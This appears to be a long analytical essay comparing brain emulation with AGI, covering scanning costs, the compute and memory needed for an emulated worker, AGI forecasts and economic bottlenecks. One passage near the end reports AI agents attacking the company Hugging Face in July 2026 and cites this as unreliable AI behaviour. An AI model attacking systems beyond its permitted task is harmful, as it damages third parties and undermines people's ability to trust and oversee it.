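Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The zebrafish project has cost a little over $10 million since 2019. The field is so small that a single large donor could make a noticeable difference.

Schons would spend the first $100 million on an organised facility for recording and scanning many flies or young fish. With enough brains, researchers could leave out one kind of data at a time and see how much worse the model became. That would show which kinds of data matter before anyone paid to collect them for a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues think a convincing mouse emulation would then attract very large investments in a human one.

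Extra money would most reliably speed up scanning, because laboratories can run more microscopes at once. It would help less with work that has to happen in sequence. Tissue takes time to prepare, researchers need years of practice, and a team might discover that it missed a chemical marker only after scanning a brain and failing to make the model work. Schons thinks better AI would run into the same delays.

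Past spending also gives a reason for caution. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the EU's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with roughly €1 billion over a decade. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 says Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". Blue Brain had no detailed map of the wiring, so its software connected neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then pruned those connections to match measured densities. A larger computer could not have made up for the missing map. The report's *Press & Media* page also identifies experimental data as the bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

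### The case for optimism

Schons thought brain emulation was absurd in 2023. The Wellcome Trust had just estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in proofreading alone. He now sees a path to mapping one in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, protein colour codes and PATHFINDER. Even if his figures are several times too low, that is a large drop in three years. Scanning also has an advantage over recording, because preserved tissue doesn't move or die and a laboratory can take as long as it likes.

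Sceptics often reply that there is still no convincing digital worm. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture only about half its neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. On this view, attempts to model the worm failed because they lacked data, and the fly model's success shows that better data can produce better models.

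This is a fair defence of the fly and fish forecasts, but a much weaker defence of the human one. If researchers have failed to emulate the worm because they could record only half of its 300 neurons, they would face the same problem on a far larger scale with a human brain. They would have to predict nearly all of its activity from dead tissue, using rules learned from other animals, and could check those predictions in a living person against only about a hundred neurons at a time.

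## What would an emulated worker cost next to an AI system or a robot?

Even with a perfect scan and the right rules for every neuron, a company would need computers to run an emulated worker. The 2026 memo on brain emulation and the AI transition has the most detailed estimate of how many, and it puts the cost at about $40,000 an hour. One person made these rough calculations with a lot of help from the AI model Claude, so they need checking.

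### How many chips would one emulation need?

The memo's estimate uses the more detailed of two brain models that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse. In this model, each neuron has five electrical compartments, and synapses briefly get stronger or weaker with use. A program would update 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per second of brain time. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the job would need about 209,000 chips. Reading the data for every synapse at every step would take even more chips.

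Nearly all of this work is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so over 99.9% of the updates happen when no signal has arrived at the synapse. An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using a formula to calculate how much the effect of earlier signals has faded. At one signal a second, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

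The saving for the whole brain is much smaller, because a neuron's voltage changes continuously and the program still has to update it at every step. The neurons alone need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the total would fall less than 50-fold even if synapses needed no computation. The memo assumes a 10- to 50-fold saving in practice.

Memory then determines the number of chips. A synapse takes up memory even when inactive, and an emulation that can learn has to store about twice as much data per synapse as one that can't. The total is about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 H100s. The memo's estimates range from 10,000 to 40,000, and the lower figures assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips, each renting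 for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour.

### Do the figures hold up?

The main steps agree with the State of Brain Emulation Report. Zanichelli and colleagues also think that memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than computing power does. They expect a human emulation to need something close to Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. They are more hopeful about event-driven programs, which they expect to cut the computation by several orders of magnitude even in the detailed model. That reduction seems too large for a human brain, given how much computation the neurons alone require.

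An emulated worker would need roughly one of the world's largest supercomputers to itself. Buying 20,000 H100s at $26,000 each, the 2025 price that Epoch AI uses, would cost $520 million. For comparison, El Capitan, one of the most powerful supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million.

The central estimate may well be too low. It depends on deleting nearly half the synapses, which nobody has shown to be safe in a detailed brain simulation. Without that step, the cost is about $80,000 an hour. It would rise further if the brain has more than 170 trillion synapses, or if a faithful model needs hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for the computation required.

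### How fast could it think?

The memo's author expects 20,000 chips to run an emulation at up to five times human speed. At that speed, the chips have 20 microseconds to complete each step, which covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. Updating the neurons takes 11 of those microseconds if every chip works at its theoretical maximum.

The estimate of five times human speed is probably too high. The memo's figure of about 5,000 chips for human-speed computation seems to count the gain from using less precise numbers twice, once as less work and once as faster chips. The corrected figure is about 10,000. Memory still requires more chips than that, so the cost per hour doesn't change, but 20,000 chips would run the emulation at only about twice human speed. A company could buy more chips to run it faster, though each hour of thought would cost about the same.

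Existing simulations are far slower, even with simpler neurons. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120th of the brain's speed, and *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports 1/65th for a model with the same number of neurons.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer where a message takes about one microsecond to pass between neighbouring computers. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would have to complete each step of such a simulation in a tenth of a microsecond. The simulation hides much of the message delay by sending messages early, since signals in a real brain also take time to arrive, on average about 76 steps in the model. But some signals arrive after a single step, so an em this fast would need very different hardware.

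### How long until an emulation pays its way?

In the memo, an hour of a senior office worker's time is worth $200. To break even, an emulation at human speed must become 200 times cheaper to run. At five times human speed, it does five hours of work in an hour, so becoming 40 times cheaper would be enough.

Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. But memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and memory per dollar has grown much more slowly. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find that it grew by about 9% a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips, and by 5.8% a year for the fastest chip of each year.

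| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Years to a 40-fold fall | Years to a 200-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 49% | 9 | 13 |
| Memory, all data-centre chips | 9% | 43 | 61 |
| Memory, fastest chips | 5.8% | 65 | 94 |

By 2048, around the time Schons hopes for a first human model, an hour of emulation at human speed would cost about $6 on the first trend and $6,000 on the second. So whether emulated workers would be affordable when they arrived depends mostly on the price of memory.

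The memory trends are the better guide for chips like today's, but they may be too pessimistic for a machine designed for emulation. An H100 is an expensive way to buy memory, because its price includes computing power that an emulation would not fully use. LineShine's computers each have 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory. If an event-driven emulation could keep most of its synapses in the slower memory, it would need fewer chips.

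Feng and colleagues also saved memory by giving their model random synapses that never change, so the program could recreate each one from a formula instead of storing it. In a test this cut memory use by almost 80%. The method wouldn't work for emulating a particular person, whose synapses hold what that person has learned and can't be recreated from a formula.

### What would an AI system or a robot cost?

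Binder's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated in 2020 that this would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, uses about the same figure for the speed of one H100 on AI work. If both figures are right, one H100 could run an AI worker for $2 an hour.

| Worker | H100 chips | Cost of an hour's work at human speed |
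|---|---|---|
| Emulation at human speed | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | 20,000 | $8,000 |
| AI system, Carlsmith's central estimate | 1 | $2 |
| AI system, top of Carlsmith's range | 100 | $200 |

The last two rows describe AGI, which nobody has built, and Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show how to build it. But current AI systems suggest that the figures are reasonable. The memo estimates that a running copy of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, which would rent for $16 to $32 an hour. These models can't yet do everything an office worker does, and future ones may need 100 chips or more. At 100 chips, a model would still be 40 times cheaper than an emulation at its fastest.

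Better software is also making AI work cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives an example in which a model costing $0.10 matched the score on a mathematics competition that a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. This is only one test, and an unusually fast fall in price, but it shows why getting emulation down to $200 an hour may not be enough. If AI systems can do the same work for $2 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay an emulation more than that. Cheaper chips wouldn't close the gap, because they would also make AI systems cheaper to run.

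For physical work, the comparison is with Binder's $30,000 robot. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he values its work at $30 an hour, or about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but even a $200,000 robot would pay for itself in about nine months.

An emulated bricklayer would need the same robot body, plus 20,000 chips. If human bricklaying costs $30 an hour, the cost of running the emulation would have to fall more than 1,300-fold to match that. Because mortar would still take as long to set, thinking faster would help only if one mind could direct several bodies.

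### Could emulations become much cheaper?

Hanson never claimed that emulations would be affordable on today's chips. At the rate he assumed in his 2001 model, computer prices would take 15 years to fall 200-fold. Physics seems to allow a much larger fall. *GATE* puts the ceiling on computing per dollar at about 100,000 times what an H100 provides, although this is a rough limit on computation and doesn't cover memory.

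Simpler neuron models would not reduce the cost much, because synapses take up most of the memory. By the memo's estimate, storing the wiring alone, at about 100 bits per synapse, takes around two petabytes. That would fill the memory of more than 26,000 H100s. Large savings would require fewer synapses, cheaper memory or a different kind of model.

Engineers might instead *distill* the emulation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate it. Training might be fairly cheap if the network could learn from the activity inside each brain region, but learning from outward behaviour alone would be much slower. The memo's author thinks distillation could probably capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts it could capture how their beliefs and memories change over months. Training for that might mean running the full emulation through months or years of experience,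 which could also seriously wrong the emulated person.

The cost of training is a weaker objection, because the company would pay it only once. Running the full emulation for a year at human speed would cost about $350 million, or $350 per copy if spread over a million copies. If distillation cut the computation to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second and the memory to match, a distilled worker would cost about $2 an hour, the same as the AI system in the table. An employer would care only about the work, even if such a network counted as a simulation rather than an emulation.

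The memo's author still expects purpose-built AI to be cheaper, because much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought and a faithful copy would reproduce it anyway. This is a good argument against a full emulation but less decisive against a distilled one, since engineers could leave out whatever the job didn't need. The more they left out, the less the result would resemble the original brain.

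### Why do copies have to be cheap?

Copying an emulation's data costs much less than providing another computer to run it. An AI model's connections stay fixed while it works, so many users can share one stored copy. Emulated workers that learn would each change their own synapses, so each would need its own computer memory.

At $200 an hour, an emulation working around the clock at human speed would earn about $1.75 million a year. Even with free electricity, its $520 million of chips would take 300 years to pay for themselves, or 60 years if it ran at five times human speed. The chips would wear out long before then. Investors would not build more emulated workers at that price, so the size of the workforce would still depend on how many people were born.

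For very rapid growth, an emulation would also have to earn more than it costs to run. At $200 an hour, renting the computers would use up everything the emulation earned and leave nothing to invest in expansion. For an economy to double every year, its workers should pay for themselves within about a year, as Binder's robots easily would. To do the same, an emulation running at human speed would need chips about 300 times cheaper than today's, or about 60 times cheaper if it ran at five times human speed.

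A few emulations might be worth running much sooner, such as a copy of an exceptional scientist for which a company might pay $8,000 an hour. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to run about 75 emulations. Working around the clock at five times human speed, they would do the work of 1,600 full-time office workers. Replacing a million office workers would take about 600 data centres of that size.

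## Which is likely to come first?

AI systems will very probably be able to do most human work before anyone can run a copy of a human brain. Without help from AGI, a human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s, and most forecasts put AGI earlier. Hanson expected emulation to come first. His reasons were good while AI was improving slowly, but the progress of the past three years has undermined them.

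### Why did Hanson expect emulation first?

Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own branch of the field had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5–10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Emulation needs only detailed scans, working models of brain cells and fast enough computers, and he guessed that these would be ready within about a century. Even if emulation took many centuries, he expected it to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI.

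Hanson gave another reason when he announced a bet on the question with Joshua Fox. Cities, languages and legal codes have adapted in great detail to their surroundings, so modifying one is usually much easier than designing a replacement. Hanson argued that the same is true of the human mind, and that the world economy has in turn adapted to human minds. He therefore expected machines that could inherit a mind's details wholesale to have a strong advantage.

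Large language models partly avoid this difficulty. They learn from large amounts of human writing, so they pick up much of our language, law and working habits without anyone scanning a brain. They learn less of what people rarely write down, such as how to free a rusted bolt.

Even in Hanson's own scenario, emulation would not stay ahead of other AI for long in calendar time. Suppose other AI needs another 300 years at the industrial era's pace, or 20 doublings of the economy at 15 years each. If emulations arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. Hanson thinks it might take twenty months, because about half of the growth could come from making more emulations rather than from new ideas.

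### Has he changed his mind?

Hanson still thinks emulation is more likely to come first, but he seems to have become less confident about it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. A few years later, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and said he was "pretty sure" it wouldn't happen within thirty years. By then he thought emulation was only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

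A later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, still puts the move to much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries". Hanson's blog posts from mid-September to late October 2026 were mostly about culture and morality, and none of their titles suggests a new view on emulation.

He has also bet Matthew Barnett, who has worked at Epoch AI, that emulated workers will come before "de novo AGI", meaning AGI that doesn't copy a brain. Barnett put the question to Metaculus, a forecasting website, under the title *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In October 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. By November 2025, 89 forecasters on a similar question gave mind uploading a 1% chance of happening before AGI. These are the opinions of small groups who follow AI closely, but they lean heavily against emulation coming first.

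The bet with Fox concerns the first time that machines with human-level general intelligence routinely control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. If emulations control most of the machines' share, Fox owes Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox the same amount. In unclear cases, they will ask whether the dominant machines are closer to a copy of one person's brain wiring or to the general algorithms found in AI journals. The bet is void if its terms stop making sense.

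The bet could take years to settle even if AGI already existed. If a brain performs about as many operations as one H100 chip, the world's eight billion people have the computing power of eight billion chips. One forecast put the world's AI computing power at about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, growing 2.5-fold over the next year. At that pace, it would exceed the combined computing power of human brains in about six years.

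### What could AI do by late 2026?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had estimated a figure of at least sixteen hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The figure therefore grew at least 270-fold in about three years, doubling every four to five months.

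If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from sixteen hours to a working year, about 125 times as long, in a little over two years. This calculation shows how quickly the trend could matter, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast. METR considers its measurements above sixteen hours unreliable, and a correction it made in March 2026 lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear test of success, and the time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that models have been improving too fast for the measurements to keep up.

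Forecasts of very early AGI depend most on the speed of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. In an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

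Less tidy work shows a similar gap. Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers still struggle to run a real café and a shop, where they have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. But AI is getting better at this kind of work too. In July 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #175* that scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on paid freelance projects, had risen sharply with the model Claude Fable.

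Robots are further behind. *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #31*, from spring 2026, reports that humanoid robots had started sorting luggage in a trial at a Tokyo airport and that driverless taxis were spreading rapidly across the United States. The taxis are real progress, since driving is a skilled physical job, but robots that sort luggage in a trial are still far from being able to repair a furnace. AI may well be able to do office work years before it can do all the work in a factory.

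This evidence shows that Hanson's estimate of 5–10% progress every 20 years no longer describes the field, though it doesn't prove that AGI is near. Meanwhile, nobody has yet convincingly emulated even a worm.

### What has deployed AI done to the economy?

The world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate, so today's AI tools, the most literal reading of "existing technology", have not yet come close to causing very rapid growth.

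The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

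In software, some of the gains from AI are lost between writing code and getting people to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The extra code presumably still had to pass testing and review, and the resulting products still needed demand.

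AI hasn't caused mass unemployment either. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker points out that the share of prime-age Americans in work has been higher only in 2000. This is evidence that machines haven't yet replaced workers in large numbers, though it can't rule out smaller losses in particular jobs.

As a test, Hanson proposed comparing how much the world pays for AI with how much it pays for human labour. He wrote that AI's share was very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low. Press reports in August 2026 put the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at over $40 billion and $65 billion, which together is about 0.1% of world output. But it is no longer rising slowly, as OpenAI's figure was $6 billion in 2024. Hanson had bet that the GPT models would earn less than $1 billion before 2025,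 and by October 2024 Metaculus gave him a 1% chance of winning.

Slow adoption could also delay the effects of AGI. *Scott Alexander's AI Opinions*, a repost of the blogger's June 2026 essay, offers ten years as a rough median for the time between AGI and its use in most jobs. Alexander notes that AI has spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way, and that AGI could do much of the work of installing itself. Ten years may therefore be too long for office work, but it seems a reasonable guess for factories.

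### When might AGI arrive?

Forecasts of AGI range from a year or two to more than a century, partly because people mean different things by it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main forecasts. They describe a large survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and when labour would be fully automated. Full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work. The median dates for the two events were 69 years apart.

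| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies | AGI | 2027–2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, surveyed in 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
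| Matthew Barnett | US growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 |
| Ege Erdil | US growth above 5% a year | 2055–2060 |

The 2026 panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

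**The fast view** depends on AI speeding up its own development. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. The economist Anton Korinek thinks fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Both forecasts require research to be fully or almost fully automated. If people still had to choose the questions and catch the mistakes, as they did in Kirgis's test, they would limit the speed of research.

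**The slow view** is based on the tasks that AI still does badly. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil points to AI's weakness at physical tasks, common sense and acting independently over long periods. Evolution spent far longer on these abilities than on mathematics, so they may be harder to reproduce. The economist Charles Jones expects the tasks that machines can't yet do to hold back growth, perhaps for decades. He still thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all of these obstacles (Jones 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper on AI and our economic future). Jones and Korinek both now work at Anthropic, so their employer doesn't explain their disagreement.

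The slower forecasts have been revised more often. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But forecasts that keep moving earlier can still end up too early, and Sarma and colleagues point out that wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. No AGI forecast has yet been tested by events in a way that would show whose method works.

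AGI might also arrive without causing very rapid growth. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett is only 70–80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would raise growth above 30% a year, though his forecasts are among the more optimistic in the table.

If the slower forecasts are right, the order is less certain than the Metaculus odds suggest. The forecasts of 2047 and 2050 are close to the earliest plausible date for a human emulation, although emulation could come decades later. Someone who believes the 2116 forecast might reasonably expect emulation first.

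### How would each route affect the other?

AGI would probably bring emulation forward by decades. It could correct the errors in a brain scan and design better experiments, but it couldn't make neurons grow on demand. One 2026 estimate divides the remaining work into three steps:

| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change as they learn | 3–12 months |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and check its behaviour | 2–4 months |
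| Scan a human brain and reconstruct its wiring | 2–4 months |

The first step is slow because each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to find the rules and another to check them. The steps mostly have to happen in order, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. The estimate's own total is about six months in the very optimistic case, which would also require about $10 billion of equipment, but more likely over a year.

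Even the longer figure may be too short. To check that an emulation still behaves like the original person after a year of experience, researchers would have to run it through that year. At twice human speed this would take six months, and a failure could send them back to the first step.

If emulation arrived one or two years after AGI, it could come before automation had transformed the economy, since Binder expects the first doubling of the industrial economy to take four to five years. But emulated workers would be far too expensive to contribute much to that first doubling.

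Somebody would also have to want to build brain emulations. *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a Metaculus question, and in November 2025 the forecast from 76 forecasters was 1%. This is compatible with the estimate of 7 to 20 months, which assumes an urgent and well-funded project. An AI company that already had cheaper workers available would have little commercial reason to start such a project.

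Brain research could also help AI development. A commenter on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* cites an argument by the AI researcher Steve Byrnes. Because brains evolved, their parts probably affect one another through many side channels that no designer would have included. An emulation has to reproduce all of them, but an engineer who only wants a useful machine can copy the main idea and leave out the rest. Knowledge of the brain is therefore likely to lead to brain-inspired AI before a working emulation.

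Hanson doubts that brain research would help AI much. He compares it to learning to program by reading somebody else's tangled code, and expects it to speed up AI by less than a factor of two. The 2026 estimate of how long emulation would lag behind AGI also includes a rough calculation that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Even if Hanson is right, AI no longer needs much help to arrive before emulation.

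### What could reverse the order?

Brain emulation could come first if AI development halted, but the halt would have to last for decades. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI companies to slow down in September 2026, but they did not propose a ban. American companies, the US government and China disagree about what to do. Amodei thinks the companies would need an exemption from competition law before they could slow down together.

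If governments did agree on a complete halt in 2026, and the agreement had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting until 2048, the optimistic date for a first human model. An emulation needs thousands of the same chips that companies use for AI, so a halt enforced by restricting chips would have to make an exception for brain research. A halt could also help emulation by freeing money and researchers, since the field now receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while companies spend hundreds of billions on AI.

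Emulation would take much less time if AGI already existed when the halt began. If governments banned more powerful AI but let existing systems help with brain research, a halt of one or two years could be enough to produce an emulation. The emulation would come after AGI, but it could arrive before AI had automated most physical work.

AI progress might instead plateau without any agreement to stop it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives four reasons why AGI could still be a long way off, and Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting it. A plateau would be better for emulation than a halt, because researchers could keep using today's AI to trace neurons. For emulation to come first, though, the plateau would have to begin soon and last until at least the late 2040s, and researchers would have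 to solve the problem of learning in that time.

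## Are there tasks only a human mind can do, and would they hold growth back?

The best reason to think very rapid growth requires brain emulation is that AI systems might arrive first but be unable to do everything. A faithful emulation could do every mental task the original person could, even if nobody understood how. The strength of this argument depends on how much an economy could grow before the tasks AI can't do stopped that growth, and on whether emulations could do those tasks.

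### How far could output rise before people ran short?

Suppose a building company divides the work on each house into 20 equally important tasks and has 100 workers, five on each task. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks at almost no cost, leaving only the final inspection to people. If the other 95 workers become inspectors, the company has 20 times as many inspectors and can finish 20 times as many houses, but it can't grow further without more people.

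Inspection is the bottleneck task here. In practice, more of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. Better-built houses, for example, might need shorter inspections. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as in the example. At σ = 0.5, if one task doubles in price relative to another, companies use about 29% less of it relative to the other.

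If people must still do a share *f* of equally important tasks, and σ is below 1, output can rise at most

*f*^(−1/(1−σ))-fold.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* derives this formula by assuming that machines do the automated tasks in unlimited quantities. The formula is the product of two gains. Moving all workers into the remaining tasks multiplies the labour in each by 1/*f*, and the abundance of machine work raises output by a further factor of *f*^(−σ/(1−σ)). If workers whose tasks are automated can't move to the remaining ones, output rises only by the second factor.

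| Share of tasks left to people | σ | Maximum output if freed workers move | Maximum output if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20 times | No increase |
| 5% | 1/3 | 89 times | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 0.5 | 400 times | 20 times |
| 25% | 0 | 4 times | No increase |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 times | 4 times |

Nobody has measured σ for tasks across the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu instead use estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.87, with 5% of tasks left to people, the formula allows output to rise ten-billion-fold. This figure is absurdly large because the formula assumes unlimited machine work. If machines could only increase the work done on each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

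The table gives limits on the size of the economy, not on its growth rate. An economy that doubled every year would grow 20-fold in a little over four years, so growth could be explosive and then stop. If automation were so gradual that the same increase took 30 years, growth would average only 10.5% a year.

Most of the growth would also come late. If tasks can't substitute for one another (σ = 0) and workers can move to the tasks that remain, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by about 5%, but cutting the share of tasks done by people from 10% to 5% doubles it. Decades of ordinary growth during automation would therefore be weak evidence that growth would stay ordinary in the final stage.

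### Could the freed workers do the remaining work?

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks someone would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then. He uses the most cautious value of σ, but he also assumes that workers freed from other tasks can do the ones that still need people. If only a fifth of the freed workers in the building company could learn to inspect houses, it would have 24 inspectors and could build 4.8 times as many houses, rather than 20 times as many. An economy doubling every year would reach that limit in a little over two years.

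How much the remaining human tasks would hold back growth depends largely on how they are spread across jobs. If most jobs include some of them, few people have to retrain. A doctor who no longer fills in insurance forms, for example, can spend the time seeing patients. But if the remaining task is repairing chip-making equipment, people who used to work in unrelated jobs, such as barristers, won't be much help without retraining.

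Past automation gives some reason for doubt. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas says American companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate the job of telephone operator, even though the technology already existed. He says the operators found other work, but at lower pay, and most were underemployed. Workers might move faster if a booming economy offered them large pay rises to fill a shortage, which nobody offered the telephone operators.

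Emulation would help most with a shortage of specialists, because a company could copy one skilled repairer thousands of times. The shortage would also raise the price people would pay for the copies' work. If output per worker rose 20-fold, pay for the remaining work could rise about as much, so an hour now worth $200 might be worth $4,000. That is half the $8,000 that an hour of emulated work would cost on today's chips. If output per worker rose 400-fold, the hour might be worth $80,000. A bottleneck that appeared late in a growth explosion could therefore make emulations worth running even if they stayed very expensive.

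### Gaps in ability and trust

A working emulation that could learn would close any gap in mental ability between humans and machines. But emulation would be necessary only if engineers couldn't close the gap some other way before emulation was developed. Emulation assumes that a computer can do what a brain does. If an emulated brain can do a task, some program can do it, and the question is whether engineers can find one without copying a brain. A permanent gap therefore seems unlikely, although a gap of ten or twenty years is quite possible.

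AI systems might also be able to do a job but be too unreliable to do it unsupervised. If people had to keep making the important decisions, the effect would be the same as leaving more tasks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to people and σ were about one-third. The table gives a limit of eight times today's output in that case, so growth could average 30% a year for only about eight years.

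This concern is no longer hypothetical, since AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks such behaviour may be a sign of "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more of it. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) interprets Acemoglu as proposing to keep AI within safe areas of use. Gans objects that this would hold back experimentation, and thinks people can learn to manage AI's faults as they manage one another's.

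Emulation might have an advantage here. A company that copied a manager it had trusted for 20 years would know more about the copy's character than about a new AI system's. That knowledge would be less useful for predicting how the copy would behave after years as software.

### Customers who want a person

Imas uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. A patient might be happy for machines to run the tests and write the report but still want a doctor to explain the diagnosis.

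In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more if a person had made it than if AI had. They bid much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies made no difference to their bids for the AI-made one. Imas infers that buyers were paying for a connection with a particular artist.

An emulation might not satisfy these customers. Some people might accept a copy of their favourite singer, but the experiment suggests that mass copying destroys part of what they were paying for. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment tested copies of a picture, not of an artist. Emulated workers are useful for growth because companies can copy them cheaply, but that copying may be what these customers dislike.

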